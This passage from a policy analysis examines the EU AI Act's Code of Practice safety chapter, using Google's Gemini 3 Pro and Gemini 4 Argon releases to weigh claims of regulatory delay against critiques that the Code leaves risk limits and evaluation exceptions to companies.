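The study covers only the first ten months of the Act's duties for models, before enforcement began. Companies may have taken the rules less seriously while the Commission couldn't fine them, as Google's late training data summaries suggest. Figueiredo reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later. Their finding is therefore evidence against the claim that the AI Act had already slowed releases, but much weaker evidence about whether it will.

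Google's flagship releases fit the study's findings. Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU in November 2025, the same month as the United States. Google held back Gemini 4 Argon for safety reasons. On 30 September 2026, the company said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and release it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Quintet's *Gemini 4 Argon Rolls Out in Canada* (2026) reported that the group consisted of cybersecurity partners and that Google opened the model to paying subscribers, developers and businesses worldwide two weeks later.

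Google applied the two-week restriction on access everywhere, not just in the EU, and presented it as a response to the model's dangers. It could still count as the kind of delay Google had warned about, since opening access in stages is one of the safeguards the Code suggests. Two weeks was short compared with the model's other delays. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the launch came after "months of delays" and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind.

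Argon also shows the main weakness of comparing European and American release dates. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies are unlikely to train a separate model of this size for Europe because training is so expensive. Google would probably also assess the model's risks only once. If the EU's rules added three weeks to that assessment, Google might release the model three weeks later in both Europe and the United States, and the comparison would show no delay.

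Comparing release dates can also miss cases where Google releases a model on time but holds back a feature built on it, perhaps because of privacy or competition law. Companies choose which reasons for a delay they mention in public, and a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it. To measure the Code's effect properly, researchers would need internal schedules that show when a model was ready and what delayed its release.

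Consumer advocates question whether a later launch is a problem. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* quotes Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who said it was "not for legislation to bend to new features" and that companies should comply before they launch. TechRepublic gives the example of X, which agreed to stop training Grok on EU users' public posts after a data protection authority took it to court. For the safety chapter, Pant's argument is stronger if the extra weeks go into tests that might find a danger than if they go into paperwork that nobody uses.

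### The opposite complaint

Google worried that the chapter would slow the release of models, while safety-minded critics worry that it leaves too much to companies. CSET notes that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is somewhat reassured that they must set the criteria in advance, which should stop a company from relaxing them just before a launch. However, a signatory may update its Framework, including the criteria. It must record its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office, but it doesn't need the office's approval.

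Google's framework allows it to consider what other companies offer when judging whether its own safeguards are good enough. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, since a criminal could use the rival's model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard. The Code doesn't forbid this argument, though Google would have to justify it in its Model Report.

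The GovAI reviewer found other gaps in the framework. Google doesn't explain when it will involve outside experts or what information they will receive. The governance section assigns responsibilities in general terms, without identifying who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The Code calls for more on responsibilities, and the full version of the framework that Google gives the AI Office may provide this.

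The exceptions to outside evaluation raise a similar concern. A company decides for itself whether a new model is similar enough to an older one, and may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Once the new model has been through the full process, it can serve as the reference for the next. Capabilities could therefore grow substantially over several models without an outside evaluator examining any of them. The drafters tried to prevent this by requiring a wide safety margin in the comparison. The exception also doesn't cover a major advance, because the new model must not score noticeably higher than its reference on tests of general or dangerous capabilities.

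The same flexibility addresses much of Google's complaint. Google sets its own risk limits, can release a model even if it fails to find evaluators, and doesn't need permission from the AI Office. Requiring a licence would give safety advocates the outside check they want, but it would also create the slow approvals that Walker warned about.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter defended it in a statement on the day of publication. They called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and said they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They had written it for the roughly 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Smaller developers would then face 20 days of testing and a long report, which would burden them more than Google.

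CSET's assessment supports the drafters on the main point. CSET considers the chapter far more rigorous than companies' practices in July 2025, when almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk. A company that must write down its limits and defend them to officials is easier to hold to account than one with no limits, even if it chose them itself. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, was also broadly favourable and noted that the Code formalises some practices safety advocates had long wanted.

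The drafters also argued that the chapter could work only with the Commission's support, and they asked for regular updates, a reporting channel for whistleblowers and a safety unit of 100 people. The AI Office has since acted on the first two requests, but its safety unit is still far smaller than the drafters wanted.
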